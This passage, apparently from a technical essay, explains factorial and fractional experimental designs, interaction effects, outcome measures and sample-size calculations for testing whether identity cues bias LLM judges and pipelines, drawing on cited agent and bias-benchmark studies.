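Yates (1937) wrote *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* as a practical survey for people who already wanted to use factorial designs but had trouble laying them out. The number of combinations remained a difficulty, and David Finney introduced fractional designs in 1945 to reduce it. According to the abstract of *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (put online by Cambridge University Press in 2009), every effect in a fractional design has one or more "aliases", other effects that could equally have produced the observed difference.

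For three channels, a tester can build a half-fraction as follows. Write + for visible and − for hidden. For each cell, multiply the signs of A, B and C, and keep the four cells where the product is +. The shorthand for this rule is I = ABC. Here I stands for a column of plus signs, an unfortunate clash with the I that denotes an interaction between two channels. The signs in the other columns are products too, so BC is the sign of B times the sign of C:

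| Cell | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 100 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 010 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 001 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |

To estimate an effect, the tester averages the cells with a + in its column and subtracts the average of those with a −. The columns for A and BC are identical, so this subtraction estimates their sum, A + BC, where A is the main effect and BC is half the interaction between B and C, averaged over A's two settings. Likewise, B is aliased with AC, and C with AB. The shorthand I = ABC gives the same pairs without the table. Multiplying both sides by A, for example, gives A = BC, because any sign times itself is +.

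An interaction equal and opposite to A therefore hides it. This can happen simply because the channels are redundant. Suppose the same name appears in three places, and one visible copy is enough to raise the approval rate from 0.30 to 0.40, with no further increase from the others. Every cell in the half-fraction leaves at least one copy visible, so all four have a rate of 0.40 and all three estimated main effects are zero. The true main effect of each copy is 0.025, because hiding it lowers the rate by 0.10 only when the other two are also hidden, which is one of their four settings. The BC interaction is −0.025, which cancels A exactly.

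The all-hidden test would have detected this. In the earlier example, with two copies of the name and a profile, the all-hidden test misses the effect but the half-fraction detects it, because it contains the deviant cell, 001. The half-fraction gives estimates of +0.05 for A, +0.05 for B and −0.05 for C. These are twice the true main effects, but the tester would at least know that something had changed. The five-arm plan and this half-fraction share only the production cell, and together they form the full crossing.

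### A half-fraction with four factors

With four factors, a half-fraction can keep main effects apart from two-factor interactions. The tester runs all eight combinations of A, B and C, and sets D in each cell to the product of their signs. This rule, D = ABC, is equivalent to I = ABCD. Multiplying both sides by A gives A = BCD, so A is mixed only with a three-factor interaction. The two-factor interactions are mixed in pairs, AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. Statisticians call this a Resolution IV design and write it as 2^(4−1).

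Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, chose it to test four additions to an AI coding agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. Retrieval (R) lets the agent search the documentation by meaning. A stop hook (S) checks the files whenever the agent tries to finish and sends it back to repair any faults. A validator (X) offers the same check as a tool the agent can use at any time, and a memory (M) adds a short cheatsheet to its instructions. The score measures similarity to a reference file on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages over three runs on 17 tasks:

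| Without retrieval | Score | With retrieval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | R + M | 0.885 |
| S + M | 0.919 | R + S | 0.857 |
| X + M | 0.921 | R + X | 0.893 |
| S + X | 0.917 | R + S + X + M | 0.885 |

The other three additions each appear twice on each side, so their main effects cancel when we subtract one average from the other. Retrieval lowered the score by 0.037, from 0.917 to 0.880. The other main effects were much smaller, at +0.011 for the validator, +0.008 for the memory and −0.008 for the stop hook.

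Ho and colleagues rejected one-at-a-time ablation because it might miss a case in which R and S help only together. Their design can't isolate that interaction either, because it aliases RS with XM. The published scores give −0.010 for the sum of the two interactions. That could mean retrieval and the stop hook interfere with each other, that the validator and the memory do, or that the result is noise. A sum near zero would be no more conclusive, since two large interactions with opposite signs could produce it.

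The factorial comparison also covers only the easier tasks. On ten harder tasks, where the additions made more difference, the researchers tested no combinations that included retrieval. Main effects measured on one set of items may not apply to another, just as an average over technical and personal questions depends on the proportion of each.

If a bias tester borrows this design and runs the half that contains production, every cell has zero, two or four channels hidden. No cell has only one hidden, so the design never directly tests the simplest repair, which is to delete one name and leave everything else unchanged. Its clean main effects can also differ from the effects in production if the channels interact.

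### Separating aliased effects with more runs

The most direct way to separate two aliases is to run the other half of the cells. With three channels, these are 011, 101, 110 and 000, where the product of the signs is −. In this half, the columns for A and BC have opposite signs, so the estimate is A − BC. The average of the two halves' estimates is A, and half the difference between them (first minus second) is BC. For the name that appears in three places, the first half gives 0 and the second gives 0.05, so the main effect A is ½ (0 + 0.05) = 0.025 and BC is ½ (0 − 0.05) = −0.025.

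The pea experiment shows how much the estimates from two half-fractions can differ in real data. Phosphate was the third factor. Yates put the half-fractions in separate blocks of land, and his plot totals allow a separate estimate of phosphate's effect from each. Phosphate appears to lower the yield by 3.5 pounds a plot in the half with one or all three fertilizers, but to raise it by 1.2 pounds in the half with none or two. The combined estimate is a loss of 1.2 pounds. The difference between the halves comes from the interaction between nitrogen and potash, which is phosphate's alias, or from noise. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, so noise could account for all of it.

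Completing the crossing doubles the number of cells, but a few extra cells are sometimes enough. Ho and colleagues added S + X + M to their original eight. The main effects alone predict a score of 0.923 for that cell, and the observed score was 0.911. If interactions among three or more additions are negligible, the gap of −0.012 combines three unknown differences, one between RS and XM and one within each of the other two aliased pairs. Adding R + X + M as well would have separated RS from XM, because the other two differences have the opposite signs there from those in S + X + M and cancel when the tester adds the two gaps. However, the scores in S + X + M had a standard deviation of 0.018 across three runs, so a reliable answer would also have required more runs per cell.

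### Choosing a design

One-channel tests are enough when the question is about one planned change, such as deleting the model's name from the judge's prompt while leaving everything else in place. The test compares the pipeline with and without that change, so no interaction between channels can bias the answer. A tester who has good evidence that the channels' effects are additive can also rely on single tests for other combinations of changes.

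Anyone who wants to report that identity makes no difference should add the all-hidden arm. It takes little extra work and detects the effect of a name that appears in several places. With two channels, it also completes the full crossing, so there is rarely a reason to stop at three arms.

With three channels, full crossing is the sensible default. It takes eight arms, but single tests and partial designs can both show zero effect in every comparison even when identity matters. A tester can spread the same number of runs over eight arms instead of four without losing precision on the main effects, although each arm's average becomes noisier.

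With four channels, the choice between a half-fraction and full crossing is close. The eight-arm half-fraction is good for finding which channels have the largest average effects. If the results will also guide a repair, the tester needs the four arms that each hide a single channel. That makes twelve arms, four short of the full crossing. Finney's abstract recommends fractions only for five or more factors.

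With five channels, the half-fraction defined by I = ABCDE has 16 arms. It separates all five main effects and all ten two-channel interactions, assuming that interactions among three or more channels are negligible. It includes production but not the all-hidden cell, which is worth adding as a seventeenth arm. The assumption fails for repeated copies of a name. With three copies, the three-channel interaction is as large as each main effect, 0.025 in the example above. If the copies always appear together in production, the tester should switch them as one channel before choosing a fraction.

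The tester needs full crossing when the answer may depend on a particular combination of three or more channels, or when they must decide which of several names to remove and have no reason to assume that the higher-order interactions are small. They also need it when real requests arrive with different sets of channels filled in, because each set is then a cell that already contains some users. The tester can leave out any combinations that can never occur.

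## How often interactions are large enough to matter

Full crossing keeps interactions from misleading a tester, so whether it is worth the extra work depends on how common large interactions are. Few researchers have crossed identity channels with one another. Most of the evidence comes from engineering and from experiments on other parts of LLM pipelines, which measure answer quality.

### Retrieval features that do the same job

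Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of four features in a pipeline that retrieves passages from long documents and has an LLM answer questions from them. Section expansion adds neighbouring passages from under the same heading. Query splitting breaks a question into up to four smaller ones. Contents search compares the question with each document's headings and loads whole pages. The completeness check searches the finished answer for each part of the question and fetches more text if a part is missing. Two models answered 24 questions under each combination, and a third model scored the 759 usable answers from 1 to 5.

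The value of a feature depended on where the comparison started:

| Feature | Gain when added to the bare pipeline | Loss when removed from the full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Section expansion | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Query splitting | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Completeness check | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Contents search | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Sum of the four | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| All four at once | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The right-hand column works like a series of one-channel tests, and contents search looks almost useless there. But removing contents search and the completeness check together lowers the average by 0.58, twice the sum of the drops from removing each alone. These comparisons are rough, since each combination's average has a standard error of about 0.1.

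Averaging over the other two features gives steadier figures. Contents search adds 0.30 without the completeness check and about 0.06 with it, so the interaction I is about −0.24. (Chong reports −0.12, using the halved definition.) The gain probably shrinks because both features supply missing evidence. With contents search on, the check also triggered slightly fewer requests for new answers, 1.40 per question instead of 1.51.

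Overlapping features interact without cancelling. Both raise the score, but each raises it less when the other is present. A one-channel test measures a0 + I, so in this example, where a0 is 0.30 and I is −0.24, it measures 0.06, one fifth of a0. In the extreme case, the two features are copies of the same name, and I removes the whole effect.

The evidence for this overlap is thin, however. Its interval, −0.23 to −0.01 on the halved scale, was the only one of eleven interaction intervals to exclude zero. Even if there were no interactions, at least one of eleven independent 95% intervals would exclude zero about 43% of the time. When two other judge models re-scored the answers, the estimate shrank to −0.07 and the intervals included zero. Chong calls the overlap suggestive and describes the rest of the pipeline as additive.

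That description may be right, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. The other pairwise estimates were within 0.08 of zero. An estimate of 0.08 with an interval of the same width would be compatible with a true value of about 0.19, or 0.38 without the halving. The unhalved value is nearly as large as the main effect of the completeness check, 0.39.

The type of question seems to have mattered more than any pairing of features. Query splitting raised scores by 0.63 on one of eight question types and lowered them by 0.22 on the type Chong had designed to benefit from it. These figures are exploratory because each type had only two to four questions. Still, a tester who can afford more runs might learn more by using a wider range of questions than by adding cells.

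### An additive model of agent components

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to an AI agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. With each combination, Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles. Liu then fitted two statistical models to the 32 average scores. The additive model has a baseline and one effect per component, for six parameters in total. The pairwise model adds a term for each of the ten pairs of components.

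Liu compared the additive and pairwise models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. With 32 scores, the pairwise model's ten extra parameters raise its BIC by 10 × ln 32 = 34.7 points. The pairwise terms reduced the unexplained variance from 8.4% to 6.3%, which lowers the BIC by 32 × ln(8.4/6.3) = 9.2 points. The additive model's BIC is therefore about 25 points lower (25.3 in Liu's unrounded figures), a very large margin. The additive model also predicted left-out combinations better, explaining 87% of their variance against 75% for the pairwise model.

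Much of this success comes from tool use, which alone accounts for 86% of the variance in the 32 scores. Combinations with tool use averaged 0.204 and those without it 0.043, partly because the tool instructions also told the agent how to submit an answer. The other four main effects explain only about two fifths of the remaining variance, and the rest is interaction or noise. The BIC result shows that 32 noisy scores are not enough to justify including ten interaction terms, but it does not show that those terms are close to zero.

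Liu also reports effects that change sign. Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tool use alone, but raised it by 0.094, to 0.254, when added to planning, tool use and reflection. These figures come from a single random seed. Over ten seeds, the first effect shrank to −0.018 and the four-component agent averaged 0.170, so the reversal may be due in large part to one lucky run. The interaction between structured reasoning and reflection, with tool use on, also shrank, from +0.126 to +0.045. The largest of many noisy interactions will usually look larger than it is, so a tester should rerun its cells before believing it.

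An effect can also reverse from one model to another. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the score of a 70B model from the same family by 0.072, so averaging the two would show no effect. The 8B model's score also fell when measured over ten seeds, though by only 0.040. The 70B model's gain comes from a single seed.

### Adding a second attribute

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark closer to the subject of identity. It adds attributes to existing test items that mention only one, such as gender, so "female employee" becomes "older female employee". These attributes describe people in the text, not its author or the user, so they are not identity channels in the sense used here. But the benchmark does show how a second cue can affect a bias measurement.

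In one task, a model decides whether a passage contains bias. Zhang and colleagues add an identity attribute to the items and count how often correct answers become wrong and wrong answers become correct. They call the second change "masking" because the added attribute can hide a failure that the original item exposed. When they added "male" to items about race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score rose only from 0.664 to 0.667, but 23% of its correct answers became wrong and 28% of its wrong answers became correct.

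In another task, the model continues a text and a judge model scores the result for bias from 0 to 100. Adding an attribute lowered the average bias score in eight of 40 combinations of model and attribute. Gemini 3 Flash scored 26.0 on items about gender alone, 16.8 when the people in them were also Black, and 28.8 when they were also White. Testing gender alone would not have shown this difference. A second judge model also found a decrease in five of the eight combinations.

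Some of the changed answers would probably have changed anyway. The main results don't show how often answers change when the same prompt is rerun, and Hao and colleagues found that models can change many answers when simply asked to reconsider. Zhang and colleagues did run a control on a third task, in which models choose the less biased option. Adding "Black" raised the average F1 score of five models by 0.102, while adding the irrelevant word "standing" lowered it by 0.008. An extra word by itself therefore doesn't explain the average shift.

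The paired items cannot show an interaction because they only compare gender alone with gender plus race, which gives the effect of race when gender is present. Measuring an interaction also requires versions of the same text with race alone and with neither attribute.

### What published engineering experiments show

Designers of experiments often rely on the sparsity-of-effects principle, which holds that main effects and two-factor interactions usually dominate a system and that interactions among three or more factors are rare. The half-fractions in the previous section depend on this principle. Li (2006) tested it on 113 outcomes from 46 published full factorial experiments in the thesis *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*. Li estimated the noise in each experiment from its smaller effects and counted an effect as active if it stood out from that noise.

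| Type of effect | Possible effects | Active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 170 | 41% |
| Two-factor interactions | 569 | 63 | 11% |
| Three-factor interactions | 383 | 26 | 6.8% |
| Four-factor interactions | 141 | 4 | 2.8% |

(The text beside Li's table gives 7.4% and 2.2% for two- and three-factor interactions, but the counts support the figures above, which Li's conclusions also use.)

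Although only 11% of pairs interact, the chance of at least one interaction rises with the number of factors. If interactions occurred independently at these rates, an experiment would have about a 34% chance of containing at least one active two- or three-factor interaction with three factors, and about a 62% chance with four. Interactions also tended to be smaller than main effects. The median two-factor interaction was about a quarter as large as the median main effect, although many interactions exceeded that main-effect median.

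Li also found that a pair of factors had an active interaction 33% of the time when both factors had active main effects, 4.5% of the time when only one did, and 0.5% when neither did. This suggests that pure reversal, in which both main effects are zero and only the interaction remains, is rare. It doesn't suggest the same about redundant names, because each copy of the name has a main effect as large as the halved interaction. Redundancy therefore fits the pattern in which Li found interactions most often, with both main effects active.

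In one of the experiments, an engineer named Lloyd crossed seven factors that might affect drag in a disengaged clutch, including the grooving of the friction material and the speed of rotation. Grooving had a main effect of only 0.067 foot-pounds, which Li classed as inactive, but its halved interaction with speed was −0.914, so its effect was about −0.85 at one speed and +0.98 at the other. An engineer who looked only at the main effects would have concluded that grooving hardly mattered. Using a logarithmic scale did not simplify the results, since the number of active two-factor interactions rose from nine to twelve.

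Most of the active two-factor interactions in the survey were synergistic. When engineers used two main effects to raise an outcome, the interaction usually raised it further, and when they used them to lower it, the interaction opposed the reduction. Multiplication produces this pattern. If each of two changes doubles an outcome of 1, together they raise it to 4, while adding their separate gains predicts 3. If each halves it, together they lower it to 0.25, while adding predicts 0. Redundant names have the opposite kind of interaction, so the direction Li found seems a poor guide to identity channels.

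The percentages may also be too high or too low. Li notes that engineers often run a small screening experiment first and drop the factors that do nothing, which would inflate the share of active effects in the full factorial that follows. The method for separating effects from noise could lower that share, since it works best when most effects are inactive and can miss some when many are real. The sparsity principle is also less reliable near a peak or trough of the outcome, where small changes to single factors make little difference and interactions can account for most of the remaining variation. A team that has tuned its prompts until no single change helps may have brought its pipeline close to such a peak.

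### The case for changing one thing at a time

The statistician Cuthbert Daniel defended one-at-a-time experiments in 1973, and Frey's group has since argued for them again. Li sets out both sides. Critics object that these experiments are less precise and miss interactions, and that they can also miss the best settings, may not generalise, and are vulnerable to drift over time. Defenders reply that an experimenter can react to each result immediately and spend most runs near promising settings.

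The strongest case for changing one factor at a time is for an adaptive version, in which the experimenter keeps each change if the outcome improves and otherwise reverses it before changing the next factor. Foster (2009), in *Combining Adaptive and Designed Statistical Experimentation*, argues that critics undervalue this ability to learn from every run, but says that it requires quick runs and large effects. Frey's group proved, for a mathematical model of such experiments, that the adaptive method captures a large fraction of the possible improvement if experimental error is not large compared with the main effects. It also gains more than small fractional designs that mix main effects with two-factor interactions, provided the interactions are not small compared with the main effects. The adaptive method can exploit interactions because it tests each factor at the best settings found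 so far, so the measured effect includes the factor's interactions with those settings.

In Chong's results, adding features one at a time gives a good pipeline whether the completeness check comes first or third. An experimenter who starts with the bare pipeline and adds section expansion, query splitting, the completeness check and contents search, in that order, sees scores of 3.60, 3.62, 3.77, 4.30 and 4.35, and reaches the best of the 16 combinations after testing five. If the completeness check comes first, the score rises to 4.31, but adding any of the other three features then lowers it slightly, so the search stops 0.04 below the best score.

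The second search would also show that contents search changes the score by −0.02. That result is enough to decide against adding it, but it would be wrong to report that contents search has no effect on answers. A bias test has to report the effect of identity, and a method that reliably finds good settings can still get that effect wrong. Identity effects may also be too small to meet the defenders' conditions. In TRUST, most of the reported effects were no larger than their standard errors.

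### Channels that carry the same identity

Genetics has a well-documented version of the problem with single removals. Most yeast genes can be deleted individually without killing the cell, but deleting certain pairs of these genes is fatal, which geneticists call synthetic lethality. Redundancy can also involve more than two genes. The yeast genes CLN1, CLN2 and CLN3 make proteins that start cell division. A cell can lose any two of them and keep dividing, sometimes slowly, but it stops if it loses all three.

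Lethal pairs are a small fraction of all possible pairs of yeast genes, but they are much more common among genes with related functions, so the average rate is a poor guide for those genes. The possible overlap in Chong's pipeline was also between two features with similar functions, since both supply missing evidence.

The main reason to be careful about applying evidence on performance features to identity channels is that identity channels are more likely to duplicate one another. Developers usually add a feature because they expect it to do something the existing ones don't, and engineers choose oil flow and disc clearance as separate factors because they are physically different. Identity channels often exist because code copies one name into several places. If a judge responds to whether the name is present at all, those channels will have a large negative interaction. Chae and colleagues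 found additive effects of a label and the true source, but the true source had almost no effect, so there was little for the label to duplicate.

A tester should therefore expect interactions to be more likely for some pairs of channels than for others. Li's 11% is a reasonable first guess for an author's name and a user's profile, which identify different parties, although the figure comes from a very different field. Two copies of the author's name are likely enough to be redundant that relying only on one-channel tests is a poor choice.

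The tester can use this difference to run fewer cells. Suppose the author's identity reaches the judge through three channels and the user's through two. A full crossing takes 32 cells. Crossing the three author channels while the user channels stay visible takes eight, and crossing the two user channels while the author channels stay visible takes four. Both sets include the production cell, so together they need 11 cells, or 12 with a cell that hides every channel. This plan would catch the effect in the earlier example, where approvals fell only when both copies of the author's name were missing and the user's profile was visible. It could still miss an effect that appears only when some author channels and some user channels are hidden together. That risk is reasonable in a first test unless a planned repair would create one of the untested combinations.

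## Choosing the outcome measure and the number of runs

A tester who runs all the right cells can still miss an effect, or report one that isn't there, by choosing the wrong outcome measure. If they run too few items, they can detect only a very large bias.

### Signed and absolute differences

Most bias tests average the signed differences between scores with the name visible and scores with it hidden, so a name that raises some scores and lowers others can appear to have no effect. Averaging the sizes of the differences avoids this cancellation, but that average is above zero whenever scores vary from run to run, even if the name has no effect.

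In an invented example, two judge models each score four drafts from 0 to 100. The steady judge always gives the same prompt the same score, and the author's name raises its score for two drafts and lowers it for the other two. The noisy judge ignores the name, but its scores change from run to run. The tester runs the visible arm twice, which also gives the difference between two identical arms:

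| | Steady judge, visible − hidden | Steady judge, visible − visible again | Noisy judge, visible − hidden | Noisy judge, visible − visible again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | +6 | 0 | +4 | −6 |
| Draft 2 | −6 | 0 | −7 | +5 |
| Draft 3 | +6 | 0 | +8 | +7 |
| Draft 4 | −6 | 0 | −5 | −6 |
| Signed average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute difference | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

For both judges, the difference between the visible-name and hidden-name arms has a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 6. Only the identical arms show that the steady judge reacts to the name and the noisy one does not.

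The tester should therefore keep the signed effect for each item and compare the spread of those effects with the spread between identical arms. If noise is the same in every arm,

variance of the real effects = variance of (visible − hidden) − variance of (visible − visible again)

Since the signed averages here are zero, each variance is the average squared difference. Subtracting the noise variance gives 36 − 0 = 36 for the steady judge, which means the real effects have a standard deviation of 6 points. For the noisy judge it gives 38.5 − 36.5 = 2, which is too small to distinguish from zero with four drafts.

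Noise can easily outweigh the identity effect in an absolute measure. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the noise is normally distributed, two runs of the same prompt differ by 0.28 on average, seven times an identity effect of 0.04. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) identifies the same fault in measures that open-source fairness tools use to summarise gaps between groups, which exaggerate the gaps because they ignore sampling noise. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) recommends subtracting the noise variance, a correction it traces to Cochran in 1954.

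The flip rate, the share of answers that change when the identity changes, is also an absolute measure. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of a model's answers changed. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%. A flip rate can also hide a consistent effect. When they asked Qwen3-32B whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, swapping the person's gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. But the swap had a clear signed effect. Changing the gender from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Few answers flipped because most biographies were far from the borderline.

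Some audits report a noise floor, which is the flip rate between runs of an identical prompt. *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of clinical AI agents, finds that none of the earlier audits it lists reports a floor for each type of action alongside its flip rates. If the floor is measured across different random seeds, the comparison between patients has to use different seeds too. In the pain study by Young and Matthews, Gemma 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs of identical prompts with different seeds. When the stated race or sex also changed, the rate was 19.3%, close to the floor. When the race or sex changed but the seed stayed the same, the rate was only 5.7%. Comparing that rate with the 17.9% floor would make it look as if changing the patient made the model more consistent.

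Even a matched floor does not separate the effect of identity from the effect of changed wording. In a medical triage experiment, Yang and colleagues found 14 combinations of edit, question and model in which the edit changed the output more than sampling noise did. In 12 of the 14, the difference was no longer detectable when the edit was compared with paraphrases that changed a similar share of the text. This comparison is strict, because a paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly. A tester who finds extra spread across items should add an arm with a harmless edit of the same size before attributing the spread to identity. The signed average is less affected by wording, because wording effects in random directions tend to cancel across items.

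### Scoring only some of the runs

TRUST's movement score exists only for runs that reach a second round, but the advocates see the fact-checker's name before the first round. Hiding that name could therefore change their first-round scores, which would change which runs reach the second. This is selection after treatment, where the treatment helps determine which cases the experimenter measures. Hiding the peers' names can't affect which runs reach the second round, because the advocates see those names only after it has started.

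Suppose an arm has 100 runs on easy statements and 50 on hard ones. In a second round, advocates move towards their peers by 0.2 on easy statements and 0.6 on hard ones, whether or not they know the fact-checker's name. All the hard runs reach a second round. Of the easy runs, 50 reach it with the name visible and 80 with it hidden. The same invented pipeline then has three different "effects" of the name:

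| Outcome | Name visible | Name hidden | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average movement in the second rounds that took place | 0.400 | 0.354 | +0.046 |
| Average movement over all runs, with zero for no second round | 0.267 | 0.307 | −0.040 |
| Average movement if every run had a second round | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

The first row uses a score like TRUST's, and its +0.046 is about as large as most of the effects reported for TRUST. It comes entirely from the extra easy runs in the hidden arm. Selection could also hide a real effect. Dietrich gives the number of second rounds for only one of the four arms in each family, so readers cannot check whether hiding the fact-checker's name changed that number.

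The main outcome should be one that every run produces. For TRUST, the natural choice is each advocate's final score, whether the run ends after one round or two. Every run also produces a published grade, but the grade is less sensitive because the supervisor takes medians, and a name that shifts one advocate's score may leave the median unchanged. The share of runs that reach a second round is a useful separate outcome. To measure how names affect revision, a tester can force a second round in every run, as in the last row, although that pipeline differs from the one in production.

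Refusals and broken answers cause the same problem. In the dialect study by Haq and Saldías, refusal rates ranged from 0.8% to 28.9% depending on the cue, so scoring only the completed answers would compare the cues on different sets of questions. Young and Matthews tested whether invalid answers were unevenly spread across the eight patient identities by shuffling the "invalid" marks among them within each case and seed, and found the real marks no more uneven than the shuffled ones. With only 70 invalid answers out of 58,080, this test could have detected only a large imbalance, but so few missing answers could hardly have distorted the averages.

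### Varying the questions and the wording

Measuring every run does not help much if all the runs use the same kind of question. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) turned 200 statements about stereotypes into four types of task and compared how often eight models chose the stereotyped answer. For nine of the 28 pairs of models, which model chose it more often depended on the task, and for five of those nine the 95% intervals for the difference lay on opposite sides of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the stereotyped answer 15 percentage points less often than Llama-3 70B when the task was to answer a question about a described situation, but 14 points more often when the task was to pick the more natural of two sentences.

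Changing only the wording mattered less. Three equivalent wordings of a question changed 10.5% of the answers, compared with 6.3% for three identical requests.

Gan and colleagues also tested how best to allocate 200 responses per model. They compared each sampling method's result with the model's average over 360 prompt templates. The templates covered 18 conditions that varied the task, the model's assigned role, the tone or the supposed holder of the belief. Using one template for all 200 statements gave an average error of 10.63 percentage points. Spreading the responses over four conditions reduced the error to 6.28 points, and over nine to 3.80. Drawing 200 combinations of statement and template at random reduced it to 1.86, close to the 1.75 from a carefully balanced sample. These errors measure how well a small sample estimates the average over all 360 templates, not how well either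 predicts ordinary use.

An identity test should gain less from extra templates, because it compares scores with identity visible and hidden on the same template. If one template adds ten points to every score, the ten points cancel. Only variation in the effect of identity across templates remains, and it can still be large. In the pain study, Gemma 3 gave patients with other names slightly higher severity ratings than White men. The gap was 0.133 points when the White man was called Greg Baker and 0.010 when he was called Todd Walsh, so most of it came from the name Greg Baker.

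The tester may also need to vary the judge model that grades the output. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) divided the uncertainty in a safety benchmark's average score among its sources. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Wording mattered so little partly because the variants kept the task and answer format fixed, whereas many of the templates in *BiAxisBias* changed them. Adding items does not reduce the error from using a single judge. If the judge is part of the pipeline under test, the tester should keep it as it is. If an outside judge grades the pipeline's output only for the test, it is worth using several.

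### Runs when every observation is independent

The number of runs a test needs depends on the smallest effect that matters, the noise, and the comparison being made. As an example, the target effect could be 0.04 and the standard deviation 0.25, which is near the middle of the range Dietrich reports for TRUST's arms. The usual aim is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning that a real effect of the target size gives a significant result four times in five.

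For that, the effect has to equal 2.80 standard errors. Significance takes 1.96, and a further 0.84 lets the estimate clear the threshold 80% of the time. The standard error can therefore be at most 0.04/2.80, or about 0.014. Write σ for the standard deviation of one run and n for the number of runs in each cell. If all runs are independent, the standard errors are:

- difference between two arms: σ√(2/n)
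- main effect in a crossing of two channels: σ/√n, because it averages two such differences
- interaction I: 2σ/√n, because it subtracts one such difference from the other

Setting each equal to 0.04/2.80 and solving for n gives the following numbers:

| Design and purpose | Runs per cell | Cells | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One two-arm test | 613 | 2 | about 1,225 |
| Both one-channel tests, sharing the production arm | 613 | 3 | about 1,840 |
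| Full crossing, for main effects | 306 | 4 | about 1,225 |
| Full crossing, for each channel's effect in production | 613 | 4 | about 2,450 |
| Full crossing, for an interaction I of 0.04 | 1,225 | 4 | about 4,900 |

The crossed design needs a third fewer runs than the two single tests to measure main effects, but about 610 more to measure the effects in production, because it also has to fill the all-hidden cell.

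An arm of 150 runs, as in TRUST, could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.08, even if every run produced a score.

Under the halved definition of an interaction, a target of 0.04 needs only 306 runs per cell, because it equals an I of 0.08.

### The sixteenfold rule

The statistician Andrew Gelman's rule of thumb is that estimating an interaction takes 16 times the sample needed for a main effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect, and Gelman assumes that it is half as large. The interaction is therefore a quarter as large as the main effect relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the sample has to be 4² = 16 times larger. With a main effect of 0.04 and an interaction of 0.02, the test would need 4,900 runs per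 cell, or 19,600 in all.

An experiment with 80% power for the main effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half as large. Interaction estimates that do reach significance overstate the true effect more than threefold on average.

The number of runs needed to detect an interaction depends heavily on its assumed size. If the interaction is r times as large as the main effect, detecting it takes 4/r² times as many runs as detecting the main effect. That is 16 times as many for r = ½, four times as many for r = 1 and no extra runs for r = 2.

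When channel B completely masks channel A, r = 2. A has an effect of a0 when B is hidden and none when B is visible, so its main effect is a0/2 and the interaction is −a0, which is twice as large in magnitude. A crossing with enough runs to detect A's main effect therefore has enough to detect the interaction that hides A in production. Gelman's rule describes a milder case, in which an effect is somewhat stronger in one setting than in another. Because of that rule, we shouldn't expect precise estimates of every interaction, but it is a poor reason to avoid crossing two copies of the same name.

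The main effect in such a case is half as large as a0, the effect with B hidden. If a0 is 0.04, the main effect is 0.02 and the interaction is −0.04, and detecting either takes 1,225 runs per cell.

### Repeated runs on the same items

All these numbers are for independent runs, but testers usually run each item several times. Suppose the variance of 0.0625 (0.25²) is the sum of 0.0400 from differences between items' average scores (standard deviation 0.20) and 0.0225 from variation between runs of the same item (standard deviation 0.15). Five runs of one item then give much less information about an arm's average score than one run each of five items. If the two arms use different items and the tester runs each item five times, the tester needs about 2,180 runs per arm instead of 613.

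Ignoring relationships between observations, or leaving out sources of error, makes results look more precise than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related observations. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large. In two of Messing's applications, the simple standard errors were 53% to 70% too small once the choice of prompt and judge was also counted as a source of error.

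Pairing reduces the noise. If every item runs in every cell, the tester can subtract hidden from visible within each item, and differences in difficulty cancel. Two kinds of variation remain. One is the noise between runs, with standard deviation s, which shrinks as the number of runs per item and cell, K, increases. The other is real variation in the effect from item to item, with standard deviation ω, which more runs cannot reduce. For a comparison of two arms, Miller's formula for the number of items becomes

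number of items = (2.80 / target effect)² × (ω² + 2s²/K)

A main effect has s²/K in place of 2s²/K, and the interaction I has 4s²/K. With s = 0.15, a target of 0.04 and, for simplicity, ω = 0.10 for all three effects:

| Effect | Items with one run per cell | Total runs | Items with five runs per cell | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two arms | 270 | 540 | 94 | 940 |
| Main effect in a crossing | 160 | 640 | 72 | 1,440 |
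| Interaction I | 490 | 1,960 | 138 | 2,760 |

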